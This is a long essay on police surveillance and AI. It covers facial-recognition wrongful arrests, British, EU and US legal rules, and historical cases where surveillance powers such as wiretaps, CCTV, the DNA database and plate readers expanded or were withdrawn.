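Some of the best-supported methods of reducing crime depend on people knowing what the police are doing. Visible hot-spot patrols are one example. In focused deterrence, police and community leaders go further by meeting members of violent groups, telling them what will happen if the shootings continue and offering help to anyone who wants to leave. A 2018 review of 24 evaluations of the approach, by Anthony Braga, David Weisburd and Brandon Turchan, found moderate reductions in crime, though none of the evaluations was a randomised trial.

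These results show only that openness and effectiveness can go together, since police are not accountable just because people can see their patrol cars. *Reforming the police through procedural justice training* (Weisburd, Telep and colleagues, 2022) provides more direct evidence from a randomised trial in Tucson, Houston and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some officers patrolling hot spots received intensive training in listening to people, explaining decisions and treating everyone with respect. They made over 60% fewer arrests than the other officers, and their hot spots had 14% less crime. Only 28 officers took part, but there was no sign that having to explain their decisions made them less effective.

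Police also need people to report crime. After a police officer murdered George Floyd in 2020, gunshot sensors in 13 large American cities recorded more gunfire, while emergency calls fell. Desmond Ang and colleagues think people became less willing to report crime. The pandemic and the protests made that period unusual, so the effect may be larger or smaller elsewhere. But if misuse of an AI system caused even a small drop in reporting, the police could lose more information than the system supplied.

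Checks can also save police time directly. Suppose a detective needs t hours to check a facial recognition match before making an arrest. A share p of the matches are wrong, the check catches a share d of those, and each wrongful arrest wastes h hours of police work. The check saves time overall if

p × d × h > t

If a check takes two hours and catches 80% of wrong matches, each of which would otherwise waste 40 hours, it saves more time than it takes whenever more than 6.25% of matches are wrong. If one match in five is wrong, each two-hour check saves an average of 6.4 hours of wasted work. If only one in 100 is wrong, it saves an average of about 20 minutes, and a busy force would be tempted to skip it.

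As the software improves, the police have less reason of their own to check its matches, although each wrongful arrest does as much harm as before. Someone other than the police therefore has to require the check, because a force that considers only its own workload will eventually stop doing it.

Accountability includes publishing enough for others to find out whether a system works, and this hardly conflicts with effectiveness. The Metropolitan Police cites more than 3,000 arrests from live facial recognition in two years, but Inside Croydon's *Croydon MP promises new laws for Live Facial Recognition* (2026) notes that the force gives no figure for convictions. If most of the arrests did not lead to convictions, the force would benefit from knowing that as much as its critics would.

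### Wrongful arrests after false matches

Critics of facial recognition have documented a growing number of cases in the United States where police relied on it and arrested the wrong person. *More Than a Dozen Wrongful Arrests Due to Police Reliance*, by Yu and Wessler, lists 14 from 2019 to 2025. Yu and Wessler work for the ACLU, which represents some of the people arrested, and much of the detail comes from the plaintiffs' side of the lawsuits.

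One of the 14 is Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother from Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland. In late 2019 and early 2020, someone impersonated bank customers there and withdrew thousands of dollars. A bank investigator sent a picture of the suspect to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran it through facial recognition and replied with Williams's name. The investigator told police in one county that software had identified her, but not who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties heard only that someone had "recognized" her as a suspect in the first county's case.

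Detectives compared the photographs, thought the two women looked alike and obtained warrants. In June 2021, security staff at a military base found the warrants during a routine identity check. Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the last charges. Location-tagged posts on her social media accounts would have placed her in Oklahoma. Police in the second and third counties could not have assessed the match because nobody had told them that it came from software.

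A false match is especially misleading because the software picks out people who resemble the suspect. Suppose it wrongly matches one stranger in a million, and the police search 30 million photographs that include the culprit's. The search will return the culprit and about 30 strangers, so a match chosen at random has about a 3% chance of being right. The software ranks its matches, which helps, but the ranking may be poor if the picture is grainy.

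New evidence multiplies the odds that a match is right by the chance of seeing that evidence if the person is guilty, divided by the chance of seeing it if the person is an innocent lookalike. If witnesses pick the culprit from a line-up 60% of the time and a lookalike 50% of the time, the odds are multiplied by only 1.2, and the chance that the match is right rises to about 4%. If the police instead establish that the person was in the right town that day, which might be true of only one lookalike in 100, the chance rises to about 77%. These figures are invented to illustrate why a line-up adds little after a facial recognition search. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

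They also show how little work a good check can take. At least four of the people on the list lived far from the crime, and police apparently never checked whether they had been nearby. In other cases, officers overlooked obvious physical signs that they had the wrong person. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her. Trevis Williams, whom New York police arrested in 2025, was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect.

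Police sometimes had evidence of innocence and did not pass it on. Robert Dillon, a crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, spent a night in jail in 2024 after a surveillance system wrongly implicated him and police accused him of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), an employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, and a search of number-plate surveillance records had found no trace of Dillon's car near the restaurant. Police mentioned neither fact to the judge when they asked for a warrant, though the number-plate records could have helped to clear him.

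The consequences can long outlast the charges. *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) reports that a woman spent six months in jail after North Dakota police allegedly relied on a facial recognition match without corroborating it. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a man whose arrest in Jacksonville cost him $45,000 and led to a court-ordered separation from his daughter. A judge ordered the case expunged, but a police report that should have been erased remained.

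Nobody knows how many such arrests there have been. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* put the documented total at nine or more in March 2026, while the ACLU counted 15 in June. A later case from Kentucky, a state not on the ACLU's list, suggests the total is at least 16. Supporters of the technology can fairly reply that this is a small number for a country whose police make millions of arrests a year.

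The known cases are a minimum, however, because many defendants never learn that police used the software. A Washington Post investigation, summarised in the AI Incident Database, found that Miami police ran 2,500 searches between 2020 and 2024, leading to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions. Fewer than 7% of defendants were told about the technology. A defendant who doesn't know about a search cannot ask how good the picture was or who else the software suggested. In June 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled that prosecutors had to give such information to Francisco Arteaga, whom a search had linked to a robbery.

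The strongest recent ruling comes from the Kentucky case. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. In November 2026 federal judge S. Chad Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". Meredith saw good reason to think the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the ruling only allows the lawsuit to continue.

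According to the complaint, the detective's department already had a policy that treated a match as a lead, not proof of identity. Several other forces had similar rules when they arrested the wrong person. *Facial recognition technology keeps making the same mistakes*, by INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, therefore calls for legally binding rules requiring corroboration, and for courts to exclude evidence from searches that police did not disclose. Telling a judge about a search takes a few sentences in a warrant application. Excluding evidence is a more serious step because it can free a guilty person, but it gives police a reason to disclose the search.

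### Britain's proposals

Britain has no specific law on police facial recognition. Forces rely on general police powers, data protection and human rights law, and their own policies. The proposals of 4 November 2026 would add a statute, a code of practice that all forces must follow, and independent tests for bias by age, gender and race. A new watchdog would monitor the police and could, in extreme cases, seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a system.

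The government sees these rules more as a way to support adoption of the technology than as a restraint. When it opened the consultation in December 2025, a minister told Parliament that it wanted a clearer legal framework for this purpose, according to Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics, Facial Recognition and Similar Technologies in Law Enforcement* (2025). Clear rules can make police more willing to use a tool because they reduce the risk of losing in court. The data protection regulator also supports police use if it is lawful, proportionate and transparent and has effective safeguards, according to the ICO's *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026).

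How much the law would restrain the police depends on wording that does not exist yet. The Home Office says police would use facial recognition only when officers believe wanted people could be in an area. In Croydon, police made one arrest for roughly every 2,700 people who passed the cameras. At that rate, a street with 10,000 passers-by would produce three or four arrests, so a force could say that wanted people "could be" on almost any busy street. The policing minister, Sarah Jones, has said she would not expect police to use the technology for an unpaid parking fine, but that leaves open which of the many offences between that and rape would qualify.

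William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, oversees how police use both. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he welcomed the plan but asked how the law will define necessity and proportionality, who will decide whether a technology works, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise. He had also watched recent deployments and seen that practice differed between forces.

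The power to seek an injunction is stronger than the power to publish criticism, but the watchdog would have to persuade a court, and the police could presumably keep using the system in the meantime. The campaign group Big Brother Watch objects to scanning everyone who walks past, so testing or supervision would not resolve its objection. The government had not put the Police Reform Bill before Parliament by mid-November, weeks before the Met's West End cameras were due.

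### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act starts from a ban and allows exceptions. Since February 2025 it has prohibited police from using live facial recognition in public places except for three purposes:

- searching for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- preventing a specific and imminent threat to life, or a terrorist attack
- finding suspects in certain serious crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years

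A country must also pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions, and police need approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency they can start first and request approval within 24 hours, but if they are refused, they must stop at once and delete the data. Because police can act first in an emergency, the objection that warrants are too slow mostly does not apply.

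An operation like the one in Croydon would probably be illegal under these rules, at least with the watchlists that British police use. The list of serious crimes does not include shoplifting, ordinary burglary or breaching a court order. Police could still look for a man wanted for rape. The EU's approach therefore rules out some arrests, perhaps most of those that British forces make with the cameras. Its effect on crime is unknown, because nobody has established how much crime the cameras prevent.

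The Act also bans software that predicts, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The ban generally does not cover predictions about places. Because of the word "solely", a police force could argue that an officer's review or one additional fact takes a risk score outside the ban.

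Other police AI is subject to lighter requirements, including record-keeping and human oversight, and police will often need approval to search recorded footage for a suspect's face. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest.

A ban also needs someone willing to enforce it against the police. In March 2025 Hungary allowed police to use facial recognition to identify people who attended banned events such as Budapest Pride, an offence punishable only by a fine. Civil liberties groups argued that this broke the AI Act. Tens of thousands of people marched that June anyway, and the police later said they would not penalise those who took part. The size of the crowd probably protected them more than the Act did.

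### American states and cities

The United States has no federal law of this kind, and Watford reports that state legislatures and police departments are still working out their rules. Existing rules range from disclosure requirements to outright bans.

Maryland, where police obtained the warrants for Kimberlee Williams, now has one of the more detailed laws on facial recognition. Since October 2024, it has limited searches to listed crimes, prohibited live use, required independent evidence before an arrest and required prosecutors to tell defendants about the search. Under those rules, police in 2021 would have needed evidence other than Kimberlee Williams's resemblance to the suspect. Indiana restricts warrants based only on a match and a line-up, as does Detroit under its settlement with Robert Williams. New Jersey legislators are considering limits too.

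Washington State generally requires a warrant for live identification or continuous tracking, except in emergencies. Since January 2026, California police who use AI to draft reports have had to disclose it and keep the first draft. The AI tool Draft One did not keep first drafts when EFF examined it.

| Place | Main requirement | Who can stop the police |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, as proposed | Proportionate use, a code of practice and bias tests | A court, if the watchdog asks for an injunction |
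| European Union | Live facial recognition only for listed purposes | A judge or independent authority, normally before each use |
| Maryland | Independent evidence before an arrest; disclosure to defendants | A judge who refuses a warrant |
| Washington State | A warrant for live identification, except in emergencies | A judge who refuses a warrant |
| Oakland and Seattle | Approval before police acquire surveillance technology | The city council |
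| San Francisco | No facial recognition by the police | The city's legislators, who have already banned it |

Judges in the EU and the city councils in Oakland and Seattle can refuse permission before anyone is harmed. An American court hearing a lawsuit like Osorio's acts years after someone has been jailed, and only if that person learns what happened and can find a lawyer. Such a lawsuit can still change how other police forces behave.

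More than 20 American cities and other jurisdictions have banned police use of facial recognition altogether, according to Yu and Wessler. A ban is easy to understand without expert help, but it also rules out searches that would correctly identify a murderer. Police under pressure to solve a case may look for a way around it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that officers in Austin, Texas, had received the results of at least 13 facial recognition searches from a neighbouring force since their city banned the technology.

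## Whether surveillance powers expand and whether they are withdrawn

Police in Austin got around their city's ban on facial recognition, but other governments have given up surveillance powers altogether. Earlier cases can help show when governments give up these powers. The questions for each case are why the state introduced the power, how it affected crime, what else officials used it for, and whether anyone later cut it back.

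### The ratchet effect and function creep

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs compared the growth of the American federal government to a ratchet, a wheel that turns only one way. The government takes on new powers in a war or a depression and gives up only some of them when the crisis ends. If it had 100 powers before a war and 200 during it, it might keep 130 afterward, and the next crisis would start from there.

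The ratchet effect is the claim that state powers expand in a crisis and never shrink back to their earlier size. The theory allows for large withdrawals, and Higgs accepts in *Government Growth* that governments reversed much of their wartime expansion when the wars ended. Because the theory is about the total extent of state powers, abolishing one power doesn't refute it.

That total is hard to measure. British government spending rose from 12.7% of GDP in 1913 to 26.2% in 1920, two years after the First World War ended, and to 30% in 1937. But Higgs distinguishes a government's size from its power to coerce people, and a state can spend more on pensions without expanding surveillance. He also attributes growth to causes unrelated to crises, such as industrialisation and wider voting rights, so part of the increase might have happened without a war.

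Higgs thinks powers survive partly because people get used to them. According to CNN Money's (1987) review of the book, he reasons that once a government has used a power, people see that their other freedoms are in less danger than the power's opponents had warned. The Met's commissioner similarly says that fingerprints and body cameras were controversial at first, although he means it as reassurance.

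Function creep is the use of a surveillance tool for purposes beyond those it was introduced for. It can happen without a crisis, because adding a use to an existing system is cheap. Suppose a camera network costs £1 million a year, and using it to catch people who drop litter would cost another £10,000 and bring in £20,000 in fines. A council would lose money by building the network only to catch litterers, but a council that already had the network would gain £10,000 by adding that use.

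### American wiretaps and phone records

In the 1920s, federal agents enforcing Prohibition tapped the telephones of Roy Olmstead, who ran a large alcohol-smuggling business in Seattle. They listened for nearly five months without a warrant. In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court upheld the convictions by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that agents who attached wires outside a building had not searched it, so the constitutional limits on searches did not apply.

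Congress restricted wiretapping in 1934, and the Supreme Court then barred federal prosecutors from using wiretaps as evidence. In 1940 President Franklin Roosevelt nevertheless authorised wiretaps on people suspected of subversive activities, and asked his attorney general to limit them to foreigners as far as possible. The FBI went much further. In 1963 it began tapping the phones of the civil rights leader Martin Luther King Jr., on the grounds that one of his advisers might be a communist. It also bugged his hotel rooms, and in 1964 it sent him recordings with an anonymous letter that he took as a suggestion to kill himself.

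The public learned of such abuses only in the 1970s. In 1971 burglars stole files from an FBI office in Media, Pennsylvania, and mailed copies to newspapers. In 1975, after further revelations about the CIA, the Senate set up an inquiry led by Senator Frank Church. The Church Committee found that administrations of both parties had used the intelligence agencies to gather political information, and that the National Security Agency (NSA) had obtained copies of millions of international telegrams.

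Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which required a warrant from a secret court for wiretaps in the United States aimed at foreign powers and their agents. A 1968 law already required warrants in criminal cases. Together, the two laws let the FBI keep wiretapping, but only with a judge's approval. Judges authorised 564 criminal wiretaps in 1980, 4,148 in 2015 and about 2,400 in 2020. Wiretaps have helped to convict many drug traffickers and gangsters, but there is no good estimate of how much crime they prevent.

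The limits of 1978 held for 23 years. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to tap some international calls without the secret court's approval. The agency also began collecting bulk records of Americans' phone calls, which showed who had called whom, when and for how long. Analysts used them to look for a terrorist's unknown contacts, and until 2014 they could follow a chain of calls three steps from a suspect's phone. If each phone had been in touch with 40 others, one suspect would lead to 40 × 40 × 40 = 64,000 phones.

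Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, exposed the programme in June 2013. Officials at first said that the agency's surveillance had helped disrupt 54 terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body, examined the phone records programme and found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. The programme's best result was the case of a taxi driver in San Diego who had sent $8,500 to militants in Somalia.

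Congress ended bulk collection of phone records in 2015. Under a narrower replacement, phone companies kept the records and supplied those connected with approved targets. In 2017 the NSA still received 534 million records, including duplicates, for 40 targets. It stopped using the replacement in early 2019, and the legal authority expired the next year. The oversight board reported that the replacement had cost $100 million and twice given the FBI information it didn't already have. This power was withdrawn, although an article on Econlib treats American surveillance after 2001 as an example of the ratchet effect.

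Congress kept another programme that Snowden exposed at the same time. Section 702, part of a 2008 law, allows the NSA to collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, including their messages to and from Americans. The oversight board judged the programme valuable. FBI staff later misused the data by searching it for racial justice protesters and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. Congress renewed the law in 2018 and again in 2024. Both programmes had alarmed the public, but Congress ended only the one that had produced almost nothing.

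### Cameras in British streets

Britain had about 100 closed-circuit television (CCTV) systems in 1990. *CCTV surveillance for crime prevention* (Piza, Welsh and colleagues, 2019) quotes earlier researchers who attributed the boom that followed to the "surface plausibility" of cameras and the political benefits of visible action. In 1993 a shopping centre's cameras recorded two boys leading away two-year-old James Bulger, whom they later killed. The cameras hadn't saved him, but the pictures made CCTV very hard to oppose. From 1996 to 1998 the Home Office spent about three-quarters of its crime prevention budget on CCTV. A widely repeated estimate later put the number of cameras in the country at more than four million, though a count by police in Cheshire implied fewer than half as many. Most were privately owned.

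Piza and colleagues pooled 76 studies from several countries and found that crime fell by 13% in places with cameras, relative to places without them. The effect varied widely. According to the College of Policing's *Closed-circuit television (CCTV)*, a summary of the research for British police, crime fell by 37% in car parks and 12% in residential areas. The 33 studies of town and city centres showed no significant effect overall, and neither did the 29 that measured violent crime. Schemes in which staff watched the screens reduced crime by 15%, and those that combined cameras with several other measures, such as better lighting and fencing, reduced it by 34%. Crime moved to nearby streets in only six of the 50 studies that measured this.

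Police mostly use live facial recognition in town centres, where ordinary cameras have done least to reduce crime. It could reduce crime there more than they have, since it can lead to an arrest on the spot. But when Piza and colleagues wrote, 40 years of evaluations still hadn't shown that ordinary cameras made town centres safer.

Councils also used cameras for other purposes, including parking fines. This annoyed drivers so much that Parliament banned most camera-based parking enforcement in 2015. In Birmingham, police misled residents of two largely Muslim areas about the purpose of new cameras. They said the cameras would deal with vehicle crime and antisocial behaviour, according to Gulf News' *Secret cameras spying on Muslims to be unplugged*, but the £3 million had come from counter-terrorism funds. After The Guardian revealed this in 2010, the police agreed to take down all 218 cameras.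 BBC News' *Birmingham Project Champion 'spy' cameras being removed* reports that they had never switched any of them on.

Elsewhere, CCTV shrank because councils ran short of money. Their annual spending on it fell by 28%, from £128 million to £92 million, according to figures in STV News' *Local authorities spending less on CCTV and operating fewer cameras*. Big Brother Watch announced a 46.6% cut, but it compared a four-year total with a three-year total. The number of council cameras fell by 12%, from at least 51,600 to 45,284.

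In 2016 Westminster council decided to turn off its 75 cameras, which would have cost £1 million a year to run. The council's report found limited evidence that CCTV alone prevented crime, according to Keystone Law's *The end is nigh* (2016). The council also complained that the service mainly helped the Metropolitan Police, who paid nothing towards it. Ten years later, the same force is putting facial recognition cameras in the borough, so a withdrawal over cost can last only until somebody else is willing to pay.

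### The DNA database of England and Wales

The national DNA database opened in 1995 to match people with traces from crime scenes. At first, police had to destroy a suspect's profile if the case ended without a conviction. From 2001 they could keep it indefinitely, and from 2004 they could take DNA from almost anyone they arrested. By 2008 the database had grown from 2 million people to 4.5 million. The Register's *Changes of legislation and policies* (2008) reports that GeneWatch, a campaign group, saw no corresponding improvement in results.

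In *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom*, the government had better evidence than most defenders of surveillance. It told the European Court of Human Rights that 8,251 of the 181,000 DNA profiles police would have had to destroy under the old rules had later matched crime-scene traces. The matches concerned 13,079 offences, including 109 murders and 116 rapes. The applicants replied that a match was not a conviction, and that most of the successful prosecutions the government described had not depended on keeping an innocent person's DNA.

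Both applicants came from Sheffield. Police arrested S. for attempted robbery when he was 11, and a court acquitted him. Prosecutors dropped a harassment case against Michael Marper. British judges had little sympathy for them. Lord Brown, in the country's highest court, called the benefits of the database "manifest" and the objections "threadbare", according to the legal magazine Counsel. In December 2008 the European court ruled unanimously for the applicants. It objected to keeping unconvicted people's profiles indefinitely, whatever their age or alleged offence.

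In 2012, Parliament withdrew the police's general power to keep innocent people's DNA profiles, even though it appeared to be helping police catch murderers. The Council of Europe's *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* describes how the new law let police keep these profiles only in certain circumstances and for a limited time. The authorities deleted about 1.7 million profiles and destroyed more than 7 million physical samples.

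The database has grown well beyond its size at the time of the judgment. In March 2025 it held profiles of about 6.15 million people, according to the Forensic Information Databases Strategy Board (2025), which oversees it. That year police added 335,933 profiles and deleted 157,392. New crime scene traces matched someone on the database 65.7% of the time when they were loaded, so it remained useful despite the deletions.

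Police also search for close relatives of an unknown offender, which exposes people who have never given a sample. They did this only 39 times in 2024/25, and each search needed approval from the board's chair or a deputy.

The ruling on DNA did not settle what police could do with photographs. In 2012 the High Court found that the Met was unlawfully keeping custody pictures of unconvicted people. Police forces still kept large numbers of such pictures, and facial recognition has since made them far more useful. Someone who objects to one kind of record may therefore have to bring the same case again when the technology changes.

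### British identity cards

Britain issued identity cards to the whole population in September 1939, at the start of the Second World War. Parliament approved them for conscription, security and rationing. Thirty-nine government bodies were using the identity register by 1950, and police routinely asked drivers for their cards. Nobody appears to have measured the cards' effect on crime.

In December 1950 a policeman stopped Clarence Willcock, who was driving in north London, and asked for his wartime identity card, which Willcock refused to show. The High Court upheld his conviction in 1951, but the Lord Chief Justice criticised the police for using a wartime law this way and warned that it turned law-abiding people against them. A new government, which wanted to save money and end wartime controls, abolished the cards in February 1952. The National Health Service kept using the registration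 numbers.

The UK Parliament passed a new identity card law in 2006. Ministers said the cards would help against terrorism, illegal immigration and fraud, and expected the scheme to cost about £5 billion over ten years. The Conservatives and Liberal Democrats promised to scrap it and did so after forming a government in 2010, though biometric permits for foreign residents continued. Only about 15,000 people had a card by then, so abolishing it disrupted very little.

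In September 2025 the government again proposed compulsory identification, this time a digital identity that people would have needed to prove their right to work. It dropped the compulsion in January 2026. Britain has now rejected compulsory identity cards three times, twice after introducing them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that surveillance powers only expand, although each rejection left later governments free to try again.

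### Recent retreats from police AI

Santa Cruz, California, was among the first cities to try PredPol's crime forecasts, in 2011, and in June 2020 it became the first American city to ban predictive policing. The council acted during the protests over George Floyd's murder because of concern about racial bias. Officers were no longer using the software by then, because a new police chief had suspended it in 2017, but the ban made it harder for a later chief to bring it back.

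The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, ran a much harsher programme. From 2011 his office scored residents on their criminal histories, and an arrest could count against them even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Deputies repeatedly visited the people with the highest scores and their families, sometimes at night, and fined some of them for things like long grass or a missing house number. The office also used grades, attendance and histories of abuse to list schoolchildren it thought might become criminals.

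The sheriff credited the programme with a fall in property crime. The Tampa Bay Times investigated in 2020 and found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount or more in neighbouring jurisdictions, while violent crime had risen in Pasco. Residents sued with the help of the Institute for Justice, a non-profit law firm. In a settlement in December 2024, the sheriff's office admitted violating the residents' constitutional rights, paid them $105,000 and promised not to revive the programme. The sheriff's office lost the power even though property crime had fallen, but this took over a decade.

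Detroit police still have facial recognition but now rarely use it. They ran 136 searches in 2021, 100 in 2023 and 28 in 2024, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). In 2025 they ran nine, 91% fewer than in 2023. BridgeDetroit reports that the department attributes the decline to rules it adopted in August 2024 after settling with Robert Williams. The rules bar arrests based on a match alone and require independent evidence before officers put a suspect identified through facial recognition in a line-up.

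Only one of the nine searches produced a lead, whereas 60% of searches in 2020 found a possible match. Police may now save the software for harder cases, or the analysts may have become stricter. The department doesn't know how many searches have led to an arrest or conviction, so it can't tell what it has lost by running fewer. Homicides in Detroit fell from 252 to 203 in 2024, while searches fell by 72%. Homicides were also falling in most large cities, so this doesn't show that the searches were useless.

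The department stopped paying for its own software in 2022, but it can still ask the Michigan State Police to run a search. If a future chief persuaded the city to relax the rules, searches could rise again within days.

### Cancelled plate readers

The largest withdrawal of surveillance so far involves number-plate cameras in the United States. The Institute for Justice (2026), which campaigns against warrantless use of the cameras, lists 284 local governments that cancelled contracts or let them lapse between January 2025 and 22 October 2026. The list excludes places that only paused their cameras or changed supplier. Newburgh, New York, appears twice, so the true total may be slightly lower.

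Secure Justice, a group that opposes surveillance, counted 90 places that canceled with Flock in August 2026, four times as many as in July (TechSpot, 2026). Reports of officers misusing the system had spread across the country. A police officer in Lufkin, Texas, faced 100 felony charges. *Where the backlash against Flock Safety is having the biggest impact* (Smalley, 2026) reports that an inspector general in Los Angeles found police had investigated 161 car owners in two months because Flock had wrongly flagged their cars as stolen.

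Function creep helped widen the opposition. TechSpot cites reports that a Texas sheriff's office used the network to look for a woman who had had an abortion, and that federal agents used it to identify people at a gun show. Those searches would offend very different voters. At the end of August, Florida barred plate readers from state highways, and the governor of Texas stopped state agencies from paying for Flock cameras. Both states have Republican governors who normally support the police.

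According to Stieber (2026), in *Growing number of cities getting rid of flock cameras*, the police chief in Bellingham, Massachusetts, told the public that the town's cameras only read number plates. He later discovered during an investigation that they also came with an AI tool for searching video in plain language. The town stopped using the cameras. The supplier had added the search tool without anyone in local government choosing it.

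Few places cancelled because the cameras had failed. The Institute for Justice lists 30 cancellations for the first three weeks of October 2026, with a short account of each. About 20 of the accounts mention privacy, misuse or residents' objections. Six mention cost or limited usefulness, some of them alongside privacy. Rowan County, North Carolina, for example, thought it could spend the money better elsewhere.

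Some cities gave up cameras that they considered useful. Tempe, Arizona, turned off its 33 Flock plate readers in August, although it said they had helped to solve crimes and it had found no misuse of its own system. The city had approved a free trial of a rival's cameras, but *Cities are kicking out Flock. The surveillance might be here to stay* (Centers, 2026) reports that the city decided not to replace Flock. The mayor thought the risk of misuse was too great.

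In Columbus, Ohio, a much larger city, the council president announced on 2 December that the city would let its contract for Flock license plate readers expire on Christmas Day. Two Columbus officers were under investigation for misusing the system. The mayor still calls the technology valuable and wants an independent audit before the city considers it again, according to Focal News' *Columbus City Council Closes Door on Flock License Plate Reader Contract* (2026).

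One city's departure from a shared network can also lead others to leave, because much of what each city pays for is access to other places' cameras. Richmond, Virginia, said it left in October because the cameras had become "less useful" now that other local governments had stopped using them. The network became so large partly because each new member made it more useful to the others.

The cancellations are still few compared with the size of Flock's network. Flock says more than 5,000 communities use its products, so 284 cancellations are equal to less than 6% of that number. It also says new contracts with cities outnumbered losses by about ten to one in 2026, though it said this before dozens more places left in September and October. *Cities Are Rethinking Flock Cameras* (Lee, 2026) notes that some cities, such as Dunwoody, Georgia, have considered the controversy and kept their cameras.

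Flock has shortened its standard storage period from 30 days to seven, with exceptions for evidence. The change may matter more than the cancellations because it affects far more drivers. But a company can reverse its own policy without approval from a council or a court.

### When governments give powers up

| Power | Why officials introduced it | Effect on crime | Other uses | What happened to it |
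|---|---|---|---|---|
| FBI wiretaps without warrants | Smuggling, then subversion | Convictions; prevention unknown | Spying on King and political opponents | Congress required warrants in 1968 and 1978; partly restored after 2001 |
| Bulk phone records | Terrorism | Almost no help to investigations | None on a large scale | Ended in 2015; replacement stopped in 2019 |
| British CCTV | Street crime | 13% less overall; none clear in town centres | Parking fines | Councils' annual spending fell by 28% in total; most cameras stayed |
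| DNA of unconvicted people | Solving crimes | Matches to 13,079 offences | Searches for relatives | Court ruling in 2008; mass deletion after 2012 |
| Identity cards, 1939 | Conscription, security and rationing | Unknown | 39 government bodies by 1950 | Abolished in 1952 |
| Identity cards, 2006 | Terrorism, immigration and fraud | Unknown; few cards issued | Little time for any | Abolished in 2010 |
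| Crime forecasts in Santa Cruz | Burglary and car crime | Not established | None known | Suspended in 2017; banned in 2020 |
| Scores in Pasco County | Repeat offending | No better than neighbours | Fines for long grass; lists of children | Ended for good by a settlement in 2024 |
| Facial recognition in Detroit | Violent crime | Unknown | None known | Searches down 91% from 2023 to 2025 |
| American plate readers | Stolen cars and wanted people | None found in an early trial; police credit them with solving crimes | Stalking; an abortion search; gun-show visitors | 284 local cancellations; network still large |

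One possible explanation for this record is that governments withdraw powers when they fail, cost too much or lead to publicised abuse, and seldom when they visibly reduce crime. This fits most of the table, since bulk phone records had produced very little, the second identity card was expensive, and the FBI and the Pasco sheriff had abused people. The different outcomes for the phone records and Section 702 fit particularly well, because the same Congress had heard about both from the same leak.

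However, failure alone is often not enough to make governments withdraw a surveillance tool. Most town-centre CCTV stayed in place although studies found no clear effect on crime there, and Chicago expanded its list of people at risk of shootings after the pilot failed. A tool that doesn't work but embarrasses nobody can last for years, because an official who removes it risks being blamed for the next crime.

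DNA retention is the best counterexample to the claim about success. The government could name the murders, and most of the British judges agreed with it. The practice ended because of a court whose judges British voters could not remove and ministers could not overrule. If the home secretary had made the decision, the figure of 109 murders would probably have been enough to keep the practice in place.

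Tempe and Columbus are weaker counterexamples because their leaders said the cameras helped solve crimes, but neither city pointed to a fall in crime that the cameras had caused. Still, elected politicians in both cities gave up a tool their own police wanted, without a court order. The hypothesis would have predicted that they would keep the cameras, at least in Tempe, where the city had found no abuse of its own.

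Crime in American cities had been falling steeply when the cancellations began, which may help to explain them. Higgs's theory is that powers grow in a crisis, so a long fall in crime should make voters less willing to accept surveillance. The argument that success leads to more AI implies the opposite. Both effects could be real, because an official who can attribute the fall to the cameras has a reason to buy more, while residents who feel safe have less reason to put up with them. The plate-reader cancellations suggest that the second effect can outweigh the first once people hear about misuse.

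How easy a power is to drop also matters. Most of these cities rented their cameras under contracts with an end date or a cancellation clause, and the police had worked without the cameras a few years earlier. An end date forces a decision, but that decision can be to renew, as Congress has repeatedly done with Section 702 and El Salvador's assembly has repeatedly done with its 30-day state of emergency.

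### Limits of the record

These cases are famous, and surveillance powers become famous largely through scandal. Suppose a country has introduced 100 powers and withdrawn ten. If historians write about all ten but only ten of the 90 that remain, half of the cases they describe will end in withdrawal, although the true share is a tenth. The table therefore probably makes governments look more willing to withdraw powers than they are. A fair test would list every power a country introduced in, say, the 1990s and follow each one to the present.

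There are also hardly any surveillance tools that everyone agrees cut crime sharply. The closest example is CCTV in car parks, which nobody has campaigned to remove. So the claim that governments seldom give up tools that visibly work rests on very few cases, and it could be wrong for a tool that worked well but frightened people.

Earlier surveillance needed a lot of labour, which limited it even when the law did not. The notes from Olmstead's calls filled 775 typed pages, and someone had to listen to every conversation and write it down. In 2015 the average American criminal wiretap still cost about $42,000. Software can now transcribe and search calls for a tiny fraction of that. Cost did much to shrink British CCTV, but it will limit AI surveillance less.

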